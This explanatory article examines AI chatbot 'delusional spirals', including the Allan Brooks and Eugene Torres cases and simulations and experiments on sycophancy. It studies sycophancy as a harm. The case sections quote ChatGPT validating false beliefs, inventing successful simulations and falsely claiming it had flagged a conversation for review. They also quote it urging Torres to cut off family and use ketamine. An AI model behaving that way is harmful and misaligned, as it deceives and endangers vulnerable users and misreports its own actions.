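# Why doubting a chatbot can strengthen a false belief instead of ending it

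## Chatbots that reinforce false beliefs, and users who doubted them

A delusional spiral is a long exchange with an AI chatbot in which a person grows more confident in a false belief as the chatbot validates it. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", but a spiral is not a diagnosis, and some of the people affected had no history of mental illness. Reports multiplied in 2025, many of them involving OpenAI's ChatGPT. The beliefs included a mathematical breakthrough, a conscious being trapped in the software and a soulmate from past lives. Several people had doubts and asked the chatbot whether any of it was true, in one case dozens of times, but went on believing. There is dispute over whether their doubts protected them, made no difference or deepened the belief, and much of the dispute stems from two cases in the spring of 2025.

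### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and occasional worries about his dog. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to how well mathematics describes the world, and Brooks remarked that current methods looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Soon he had a theory that numbers are not static but "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics."

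His first doubt came early. He recalled in an interview for Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he asked ChatGPT how he could be making mathematical discoveries when he had not graduated from high school. ChatGPT answered that not having graduated was probably an advantage, since it gave him "a unique perspective."

The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from the lawsuit Brooks filed against OpenAI in November 2025, documents his later doubts in more detail and quotes dated messages. A complaint presents one side's case, and his lawyers chose the excerpts, but the messages do show ChatGPT's wording. Brooks asked for an honest opinion of his ideas and wanted to know whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and said his questions made people uncomfortable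 because most people learn to accept the structure of knowledge without questioning its foundations.

Then ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. He asked whether it was "stuck in some role playing loop" and whether all this existed only inside the conversation. At 2:56 a.m. on May 13, ChatGPT praised the question and denied the suggestion, citing his nights of debugging code as proof that the work was real. It also made his doubt part of the story, saying that every system that redefined a field started with someone wondering whether they were alone in seeing it. Brooks kept asking for proof as well, but the proof came from ChatGPT itself, which reported simulations that had worked.

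On May 19, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was crazy and in some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that the brother had not been there for the whole process, and listed reasons why Brooks was not deluded. It counted his caution among them, saying that he had "asked for peer review, verification, and expert opinion" and had stayed grounded through fear and doubt.

Brooks's lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times over four weeks, and allege that it reassured him every time. They put his use at over 300 hours in 21 days, or about fourteen hours a day. In that period he also sent emails, drafted with ChatGPT's help, warning the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies about the threat to encryption.

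Nobody wrote back, and the complaint and the interview emphasize different effects on Brooks. According to the complaint, ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the discoveries and told Brooks that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable," and he grew more paranoid. According to the interview, the silence first made him less certain. Both may have happened over the same days. An unanswered email is weak evidence against a discovery, and Brooks had a chatbot to explain it away.

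The accounts agree that a second chatbot ended Brooks's belief. He described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the preceding weeks' conversations. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." Brooks asked Gemini and other products more questions, then confronted ChatGPT. It defended the story at first, but after a long exchange it conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight." By then Brooks no longer needed the admission, which he had been requesting for weeks.

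Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that after the spiral, Brooks told ChatGPT that somebody had to report its behaviour to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review. Brooks, by then wary, pressed it on whether this was true, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it had manually triggered a review flag. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability.

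A man who had already realized once that the chatbot was misleading him questioned it again and got another false assurance. Expertise did not help much either. Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, told the journalist Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he knew how these systems worked but still found the chatbot so adamant that he wondered whether he was mistaken. He settled the question by writing to OpenAI.

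Adler also ran some of the transcripts through classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and made public. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged about 86 percent of its messages for "unwavering agreement" and about 91 percent for affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between conversations. These percentages cover all of ChatGPT's messages in that conversation, so they do not measure how it responded when Brooks objected. The quoted exchanges are better evidence of that, though there are few of them.

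### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled from outside. The New York Times reported his story in June 2025 from his transcripts, and other outlets relayed it. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Torres he was one of the "souls seeded into false systems" to wake them from within, suggested that he abandon friends and family, and called ketamine a "temporary pattern liberator." He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. When he asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough, ChatGPT said he could.

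Torres's recorded doubt is much blunter than anything Brooks wrote during his spiral. He told the chatbot, "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," according to the Times report quoted in Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. ChatGPT replied that he had been "supposed to break" and added, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also claimed that it had done the same to twelve other people and was undergoing a "moral reformation."

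When Torres accused the chatbot of flattery, it admitted to worse, but its confession flattered him too. ChatGPT told him that he was the first to survive and demand reform, and that only he could make sure nobody else suffered the same fate. "It's just still being sycophantic," Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Times about the exchange. Torres had stopped trusting what the chatbot told him about the simulation, at least for a moment, but he accepted what it told him about itself. By the time of the report, he believed that it was his task to protect ChatGPT's morality.

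In these reports, Brooks's episode has a clear end but Torres's does not. The chatbot defended the belief when Brooks doubted it, whereas it conceded to Torres in a way that led to a new belief. Neither answer directed the user to anything outside the conversation that could have settled the matter.

### Why chatbots lean towards agreement

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. It can then continue any passage, but it is not yet a useful assistant, so developers add a stage called preference tuning. People rate the model's answers or choose between two of them, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers turn the ratings into a score, called the reward signal, and train the model to raise it.

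People's approval is only loosely tied to accuracy. Someone who asks about a pet theory may not be able to judge whether an objection is correct, but can tell whether the chatbot is objecting or complimenting them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) note that people tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, both in the ratings they give it and in how much they use it. If users prefer confirming answers slightly more often than correct ones that contradict them, training will favor confirmation. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate what the user says or seems to want, at the expense of accuracy. This can happen without anyone intending it, although Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed for it.

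In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the change weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update. Brooks asked about pi the following month, so the withdrawal did not eliminate the sycophancy.

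A chatbot's agreement can easily lead to a spiral. The user states a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user, now a little more confident, states it more firmly, and the chatbot validates that too. Memory can carry this process across conversations. That same April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. Micky Small, a Los Angeles screenwriter featured in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, says her own spiral began around the time of that change, as did those of many people she has met since.

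OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent by its own measure. The company retired GPT-4o in 2026. OpenAI's percentages are not comparable with Adler's, which come from a single conversation that had already gone badly wrong. Futurism reported that sycophancy appeared in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages in logs from users who spiralled.

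### How many cases there are

The Human Line Project, a support and advocacy organisation, has the fullest collection of cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded it after a relative's spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases from it, and link serious cases in general to at least 14 deaths. By the time of the CBS News report, Brisson had heard from more than 400 people. Researchers who rely on published accounts have had far fewer cases. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes a simulation study its researchers based on 18 publicly reported cases. A handful of cases have reached the courts. Brooks's lawyers filed his suit together with six others, which they list in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025).

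This evidence doesn't show how common spirals are. People come to the Human Line because they saw an article or searched for help, and nobody knows how many others had the same experience and told no one.

The only figure given as a share of users comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. NPR could not verify the estimate. According to a commentary from Georgetown Law, OpenAI did not describe its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable. The estimate also covers possible signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT reinforced a false belief, so it would include a person with a long-standing psychotic illness who asks ChatGPT for help. It might miss someone like Brooks, who was calmly discussing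 number theory.

These totals also don't show how many of the people questioned the chatbot along the way, or what they asked.

### Three things that pass for skepticism

Brooks's 50 reality checks may not all have been acts of skepticism, because the word "skepticism" covers at least three different things.

A user can doubt the claim itself. Brooks did this when he asked how somebody without a high-school diploma could be making discoveries. He was giving a reason why the theory was unlikely, and a good answer would have addressed that reason.

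A user can also doubt the chatbot itself, questioning whether it is honest or merely flattering, as Torres did when he told it to stop gassing him up. A user can have this doubt without the other kind. Torres stopped trusting the flattery and then took up a new belief from the same chatbot.

A request for reassurance is phrased as a doubt, but the person asking expects a comforting answer. The plainest example is from Small's case. ChatGPT had promised that she would meet a soulmate named Aven, who did not exist, on a beach. While waiting there, she wrote, "You're sure she's going to be here," and ChatGPT said it was "absolutely sure." Brooks was probably also seeking reassurance when he asked whether he sounded crazy, though he did ask for honesty, and it is hard to tell a request for reassurance from a real doubt by the words alone. Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man who spent six months on an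 AI therapy project that ChatGPT had encouraged, repeatedly asked it, "Are you sure this is real?" He might have wanted the truth, a yes, or quite possibly both.

The distinction matters because an agreeable chatbot is likely to reply differently in each case. If the user seriously doubts the claim, the chatbot is likely to concede that it may be false. If the user accuses it of flattery, it is likely to apologize or confess. If the user seems to want reassurance, it is likely to give it, which strengthens the false belief. The count of more than 50 does not separate Brooks's questions into these three kinds.

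### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that doubt does not reliably stop a spiral is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that doubting leaves the user worse off than not doubting.

The cases are good evidence for the weak claim that doubt is not a reliable safeguard, since it failed repeatedly in the same person. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks and Torres both came to suspect their chatbots might be sycophantic but continued to spiral. Small asked repeatedly whether Aven was real, and ChatGPT insisted that Aven was "not imaginary." She believed it until she had waited in vain a second time, at a bookstore an hour and a half from her home. Nicholls asked his question for months and recognised his situation only when he saw a television segment about Brooks.

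Case histories can't show on their own that doubting a chatbot strengthens a false belief, because they don't show what would have happened without the doubt. If Brooks had never asked whether he was crazy, he might have drifted away from chronoarithmics after a week or believed in it for a year.

Collecting more cases of the same sort would not show whether doubt raises or lowers the risk of a spiral, because people who questioned the chatbot and dropped the belief have no reason to join a support group. In an invented example, a support group gathers 300 spirals and finds that 100 of the people had voiced doubts. Those cases could come from a population of 1,000 at-risk users, of whom 800 doubted and 200 did not. If 700 of the doubters dropped the belief and everyone else spiralled, doubt would have cut the risk from 100 percent to 12.5 percent. The same cases could also come from a population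 of 1,000 in which only 100 doubted. If all 100 spiralled, along with 200 of the other 900, the risk was 100 percent for doubters and about 22 percent for everyone else. The support group's records would be identical for either population.

Even within a single case, the timing makes cause hard to establish. Brooks asked about role-playing after ChatGPT had told him that he could break the world's encryption. As the story became more extravagant, there was more to doubt, so his doubts and his conviction could have grown together without the doubts strengthening the conviction.

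The strong claim, that doubting a chatbot can strengthen a false belief, is plausible because of how ChatGPT replied to Brooks. It told him that pioneers feel the same doubts and that his requests for verification showed he was sane. It is easy to imagine such replies making him surer, but nobody measured his confidence before and after them. The question he finally put to Gemini also expressed a doubt, much like those he had been raising with ChatGPT for weeks.

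## The view that doubt is not enough: how an ideal reasoner can still be misled

In a simulation, unlike in the case histories, researchers can compare how the same conversation goes with a trusting user and with a suspicious one. Chandra and colleagues did this in February 2026 with simulated users who reason perfectly, so none could go wrong through carelessness or wishful thinking. Suspicion helped these users a great deal, but a few still became almost certain of something false.

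### Bayes' rule in odds form

Perfect reasoning here means following Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 99 percent to odds of 99 to 1. When evidence arrives, the reasoner multiplies:

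new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a student thinks her essay is as likely to be good as bad, and shows it to a teacher who praises 90 percent of good essays and 30 percent of bad ones. The teacher's praise has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises her odds that the essay is good from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. Her best friend praises every essay, good or bad, so the friend's praise has a ratio of 1 and should not change her odds.

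If the student wrongly assumes that her friend judges essays the way the teacher does, she will also become 75 percent confident after hearing the friend's opinion. She multiplies correctly but uses the wrong ratio because she is mistaken about her source.

### One round of the simulated conversation

The simulated user is unsure about a single fact, written H, which is either 0 or 1. In Chandra and colleagues' example, H is 1 if vaccines are safe and 0 if they are dangerous. In every run the true value is 1, and the user initially gives each value a 50 percent chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

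The user begins by voicing an opinion, which the program picks at random, weighted by her current belief. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about 70 percent of rounds and otherwise says they are safe.

The chatbot then privately looks up k pieces of data that bear on the question. In the simulations, k is 2, so the data could be two news headlines. Each headline supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.

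Next, the chatbot tells the user about one of the headlines. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim about a headline would most raise her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues, who tested leading models in 2025 and measured a rate of 50 to 70 percent.

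Finally, the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts. The chatbot supports whichever opinion she voices about whether vaccines are safe. It isn't set up to convince her of a particular view, and it has no access to the truth about vaccine safety.

Chandra and colleagues say a catastrophic delusional spiral has occurred if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. The threshold represents confidence high enough that somebody might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

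A headline has a probability of 3/5 under one hypothesis and 2/5 under the other, so a trusting user multiplies the odds of whichever hypothesis a reply supports by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, eleven replies supporting the false hypothesis raise its odds to about 86 to 1, and a twelfth raises them to about 130 to 1, which is above 99 percent. Each reply supporting the true hypothesis cancels one of these, so a spiral takes twelve more replies for the false hypothesis than for the true one.

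Six in ten of an impartial chatbot's replies favor the truth, so the chance that replies favoring the falsehood ever outnumber the others by twelve is only (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. This is the baseline for a trusting user, since even an honest source occasionally gives someone a long run of misleading replies.

### Users who take the chatbot at its word

Chandra and colleagues paired two kinds of user with two kinds of flattering chatbot and ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π, in steps of 0.1. The naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial, while the informed user knows it may flatter. One chatbot can invent facts to agree with the user, and the other can only choose among true ones.

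| User | Flattering replies | Where spirals exceed the impartial baseline | Highest rate of spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | may be false | every π from 0.1 | 50 percent |
| Naive | always true | every π from 0.1 | about 15 percent, calculated from the settings |
| Informed | may be false | π from 0.1 to 0.5 | about 1.5 percent or less |
| Informed | always true | every π from 0.2 | about 1.5 percent or less |

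The naive user is caught in a feedback loop. Suppose the chatbot always flatters her, and she happens to say in the first round that vaccines are dangerous. It gives her a headline that supports this view, and her confidence that they are dangerous rises to 60 percent. That makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again, and further confirmations raise her confidence to 69 and then 77 percent. Had she started by saying that vaccines are safe, she would probably have become just as certain of the truth. Half of the users end up on each side, regardless of which side is right.

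The loop can occur even when only some of the replies are flattering. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found that 44.5 percent of naive users spiralled at π = 0.8. At π = 0.1, where nine replies in ten are honest, the settings imply that at most about 3 percent would spiral, still several times the baseline.

These chatbots both lie and flatter, so Chandra and colleagues also tested one that lies without flattering. It invents facts at random, regardless of what the user has said. Naive users spiralled with this chatbot too, but less often than with the flattering one at every π above zero. At π = 1 its replies amount to coin tosses, and those supporting the false belief get twelve ahead within 100 rounds about 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the flattering chatbot. The flattering chatbot misleads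 users more often because its replies depend on their opinions.

A chatbot that can report only true headlines is much safer, but it can still choose which headline to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her with a true headline unless both headlines point the other way, which happens in 36 percent of rounds (0.6 squared). It can therefore support her in the other 64 percent, whereas an impartial source would do so in only 40 percent.

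Most naive users do not spiral with a truthful flatterer. While a user is undecided, she voices each opinion equally often, and the flatterer's replies favor the truth 60 percent of the time, the same rate as an impartial chatbot's. Most replies support the falsehood only when she is more than about 71 percent confident in it, because she then voices it so often. Seeing three more misleading headlines than accurate ones at the start is enough to make her that confident. At π = 1, this gives a spiral rate of no more than about 15 percent.

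That relatively low figure depends on there being only two headlines, a number Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. A flatterer with ten headlines would find a true one to support the falsehood in more than 99 percent of rounds, and would be nearly as dangerous to a naive user as one that invents headlines. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than ten facts to choose from. Requiring it to cite real sources would limit what it can make up, but it could still leave out facts that contradict the user's false belief.

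### Users who know about flattery

The informed user has an unusually strong form of the doubt about the chatbot described in the previous section. She knows from the first message both ways the chatbot chooses its replies, including that it may invent facts. The only thing she doesn't know about the chatbot is π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she revises both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines.

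Her suspicion makes agreement weaker evidence. If she knew that π was 0.5, a reply confirming her opinion would multiply her odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, because a flatterer might have said it anyway. At π = 0.8 the ratio falls to 1.05, and 100 confirmations would leave her just short of 99 percent confidence. At π = 1 agreement is no evidence at all. A reply that contradicts her still has its full weight as evidence, since only an impartial reply would contradict her.

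On average, the informed user's estimate of π eventually tracks the true rate. When the chatbot rarely flatters, she comes to trust it and learns that vaccines are safe. If it flatters constantly, she starts to ignore it, and her confidence that vaccines are safe stays near 50 percent.

Some runs still end in a spiral, most often when the flattery is moderate. With a chatbot that may invent facts, the rate is above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5 and declines from 0.6 upwards. This is because the user has to work out whether the chatbot is agreeing to flatter her or because she is right. At π = 0.3, the chatbot agrees 58 percent of the time when she says that vaccines are dangerous. If vaccines really were dangerous, a perfectly honest chatbot would agree 60 percent of the time, and she could hardly tell the two apart in a hundred rounds. At π = 0.9, the chatbot agrees 94 percent of the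 time, which is more often than an honest source would agree whether or not vaccines were dangerous.

A user can notice moderate flattery when she voices the opposite opinion, because the chatbot agrees with that too. But the surer she becomes of her own opinion, the less often she voices the opposite one. If she gets several misleading replies early on, she can conclude that the chatbot is fairly reliable and that vaccines are dangerous, and then she seldom says anything that would expose the mistake.

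Truthful flattery is worse for the informed user than flattery with invented facts, the opposite of the result for the naive user. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Another reason is that, under these settings, a truthful flatterer can agree with her only when a supporting fact exists, so its agreement is still some evidence. Even at π = 1, a confirming reply multiplies her odds by about 1.3. She is right to keep listening, and on average she moves towards the truth, but a run of bad luck can mislead her more than it could with a chatbot she had learned to ignore.

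The size of these effects is easy to miss because the published charts use different scales. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that the vertical axis runs to 60 percent for the naive user but only to 1.5 percent for the informed user. Chandra and colleagues describe the informed user's rate as significantly above the baseline, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 10,000 runs per setting, a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant. A trusting user with a completely honest chatbot goes wrong about 0.8 percent of the time, which is close to the rate for a suspicious user with a flattering one. Konigsberg's informed users spiralled in fewer than 0.2 percent of conversations at every π. These conversations were shorter, and Konigsberg ran only 800 to 1,500 of them per setting, too few to measure such a rare event well.

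Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." That is a fair point about any rare harm, but we can't use the simulated rates to estimate how many ChatGPT users are affected, because the rates depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues call arbitrary. Comparing the two simulated users is more informative about doubt as a defence. Suspicion cut the worst rate from one in two to around one in seventy or lower, which supports the weak claim about doubt but not the strong one.

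Konigsberg argues that suspicion does hidden harm to other people. In an extended version of the simulation, the user talks to a friend for ten rounds after leaving the chatbot. She honestly reports what she now believes to be likely evidence, and the friend trusts her. At π = 0.8, the friend of a naive user ends up 9.8 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. The friend of an informed user loses 9.4 points, even though the informed user herself hardly ever spirals. Konigsberg concludes that the informed user passes on bias without raising alarm because she sounds moderate.

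The numbers have a less worrying explanation. The informed user has stopped trusting a bad source and has no other, so her belief stays close to 50 percent and her reports point about as often one way as the other. Her friend doesn't learn the truth from her, but isn't pushed far towards the falsehood either. This appears as a loss when compared with a friend who did learn the truth. The moderate tone of her reports also plays no part in the simulation, because the friend trusts wild and mild reports equally.

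### How far the simulation resembles a real conversation

Chandra and colleagues argue that if their ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people should be too, because she represents an upper limit on human resistance. People also have disadvantages that she lacks. Brooks and Torres came to suspect flattery only after it had already affected them, and neither could go back and give every earlier message its proper weight. Some people who notice flattery also decide they don't mind it.

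In another respect, real people are better off than the simulated user, who has nobody else to ask. They can telephone a mathematician or, as Brooks did to get out of his false belief, open a different chatbot. So the result limits what people can achieve by reasoning about the chatbot from inside the conversation, but not what they can achieve by looking elsewhere.

The even starting odds also matter. Many people at least regard vaccine safety as an open question, but a sensible person would put the chance that a recruiter without a high-school diploma has overturned number theory at far less than one in a thousand. The simulated user voices opinions in proportion to her belief, so at those odds she would hardly ever mention the idea for the chatbot to reinforce. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals in all conditions. Real users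 also raise ideas they barely believe to see how the chatbot responds. The simulation leaves this out, so it explains how a suspicion the user already takes seriously grows better than it explains how an outlandish one starts.

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the simulation reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question. Under its stated assumptions, the simulation shows that flattery is enough to mislead a flawless reasoner, so we can't assume that anyone who spirals into a false belief must have been thinking badly.

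### The prosecutor and the judge

A reasoner who knows exactly how her source operates can still end up worse off for listening to it, which may seem paradoxical. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011.

In their example, a judge convicts a defendant if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and a perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only those 30. The prosecutor wants more convictions and may choose how to investigate, but must report the outcome truthfully. So the prosecutor picks a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and correctly concludes that anyone it incriminates has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor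 gets 60 convictions, half of them wrong, without lying.

The judge's beliefs are accurate on average. Across all 100 cases, the judge assigns a 50 percent chance of guilt to 60 people and a zero percent chance to the other 40, which averages to the correct 30 percent. The prosecutor can't change that average, but can increase the number of cases that reach the probability of guilt at which the judge acts. A flattering chatbot can do something similar to an informed user. It can't make her wrong on average if her assumptions are right, and probability theory limits how often she can become nearly certain of a falsehood. But it can make her nearly certain of one somewhat more often than an impartial chatbot would.

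The comparison is loose in one respect, because the prosecutor designs the test to win convictions, while the simulated chatbot is programmed only to agree with the user's last statement.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Also in February 2026, Batista and Griffiths examined a simpler case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot gives examples one would expect if the user were right, rather than searching for the most flattering fact.

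In their derivation, a user has seen some initial evidence d₀ and has a degree of belief in each possible hypothesis, written p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis h* with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores h* and draws its next example from the real world. If it keeps doing so, the user's belief converges on the true hypothesis, provided that it is among those she is considering. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example d from p(d | h*), the examples that h* would produce. She takes this for news about the world and updates. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received, her new belief is

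average of p(h | d₀, d) = p(h | d₀)

which is the belief she started with. The reason is that the chatbot's examples arrive exactly as often as she expects. Before seeing the next example, she works out how probable it is by taking what each hypothesis predicts and weighting it by her belief in that hypothesis. The chatbot's example comes about by the same recipe, since she picks h* according to her beliefs and the chatbot then draws from h*. Evidence that matches her expectations perfectly can't shift her beliefs on average, and the truth appears nowhere in the calculation.

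Suppose a user is 60 percent confident in a claim, and a chatbot's examples carry the same 3/5 and 2/5 probabilities as the headlines. She voices the claim 60 percent of the time, and the chatbot supports it with probability 0.6. She voices the opposite the other 40 percent of the time, and the chatbot gives an example supporting the claim with probability 0.4. Overall, 52 percent of examples support the claim and raise her confidence to about 69 percent, while the other 48 percent lower it to 50 percent. Her average confidence therefore stays at 60 percent.

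No individual user stays at the average, however, and after many rounds each is nearly certain. Out of 100 such users, about 60 will be sure of the claim and about 40 sure of the opposite, whether or not the claim is true. None of them has learned anything, though each has what looks like a long record of evidence.

Batista and Griffiths stress that this requires no bias on the user's part. But they assume a naive user, who never considers that the examples might depend on what she said. Their derivation therefore doesn't show how much doubting the chatbot would help.

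### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction on 557 people. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which the player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind them. Wason's players tended to guess a narrow rule, such as even numbers going up, and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was any increasing numbers, so these sequences always fit it too, and the players took that as proof of their guess.

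In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each participant talked to a chatbot running GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Batista and Griffiths assigned participants to five groups and varied how the chatbot chose sequences after the first one. In one group it chose sequences that fit the participant's guess. In another it chose sequences that contradicted the guess, so someone who thought the numbers went up by two might see 2-8-14. A third group got random even numbers from a list prepared in advance. The fourth group used an unmodified GPT-5.1, and the fifth used one instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent.

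| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5 percent | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1 percent | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4 percent | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9 percent | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot did worst at the puzzle and became slightly more confident. Those given random sequences lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate, since 70 percent of them were still wrong. With the enthusiastic chatbot, 11.8 percent of people found the rule, twice the rate with the unmodified one. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that praise caused the poor results. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

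The chatbot could mislead people without using false examples, as the truthful flatterer does in the simulation, because every sequence that fitted both the participant's guess and the real rule was a genuine example. Random sequences worked better than deliberate contradiction. A sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but still rises in equal steps, so it may have led people to the next wrong guess, whereas random sequences had no connection with anybody's guess.

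Some of the comparisons are weaker than the overall pattern. The difference in discovery between the chatbot that fitted guesses and the one that contradicted them could easily be chance (p = 0.143). The unmodified chatbot did worse than the one that contradicted guesses, but the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The large gap between random sequences and the unmodified chatbot is very unlikely to be chance, but Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison in advance. They also describe the unmodified chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that fitted guesses, but their equivalence margin for discovery rates was 11.9 percentage points, which is generous when the rates are 5.9 and 8.4 percent.

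In the random group, 16.1 percent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Perhaps people who kept failing gave up. But even if all the dropouts in the random group had stayed and failed to find the rule, that group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent. Batista and Griffiths disclose that they departed from their registered plan in a few ways, such as recovering partial data from people who didn't finish.

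The experiment has more serious limits as evidence about spirals. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle for $1.10, and nobody had a stake in whether the numbers were even. A rise of 5.4 points out of 100 is small. Batista and Griffiths also suggest that the chatbot might have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit, so it may have been following instructions rather than responding to please the user. No group was warned about flattery or told to challenge the chatbot, so the experiment tested how selective evidence affects people who trust the chatbot.

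### The feedback loop in real chat logs

Both papers depend on a loop in which the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies and the replies shape her beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for this loop in about 390,000 messages from conversations in which users had become delusional. The users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of their messages, and the chatbots did so in 28.6 percent of theirs. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the sequence of messages, one with influence in both directions and one without the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted far better (p < 0.001).

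This is evidence that chatbots' endorsements help predict what these users say next, which is an assumption in the simulations. But it comes from conversations that had already gone wrong, so it can't show how often the loop develops. A message endorsing a delusion is also only a rough sign of its writer's confidence.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, worked out when such a loop should become a trap. They treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously. If x is the logarithm of the user's odds, so that x = 0 means undecided, their equation in the simplest case is

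dx/dt = ax − 2r sinh x

The first term is the push from flattery, which grows with her conviction. The second is her own tendency to drift back towards being undecided, and r sets its strength. Near x = 0, sinh x is almost equal to x, so the outcome depends on whether a is larger than 2r. Below that threshold, any slight leaning fades. Above it, the undecided state is unstable, and the user becomes strongly convinced one way or the other and stays that way. In the equations, a strong enough stream of authentic outside evidence can dislodge her, which resembles how Brooks's belief ended.

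The push a is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much she likes flattery. Ghosh and colleagues define the informed user as one whose liking for flattery is about zero, which brings a to about zero as well. Suspicion therefore removes the push from flattery in their model, whereas Chandra and colleagues found that a small risk remained. But this result follows from the definition, and Ghosh and colleagues have no data from people to support it. Their equations agree with the earlier simulation about the truthful flatterer. A chatbot that picks real evidence to suit the user's current belief adds a separate push, which can hold her in the trap even if she is immune to compliments.

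### An experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices

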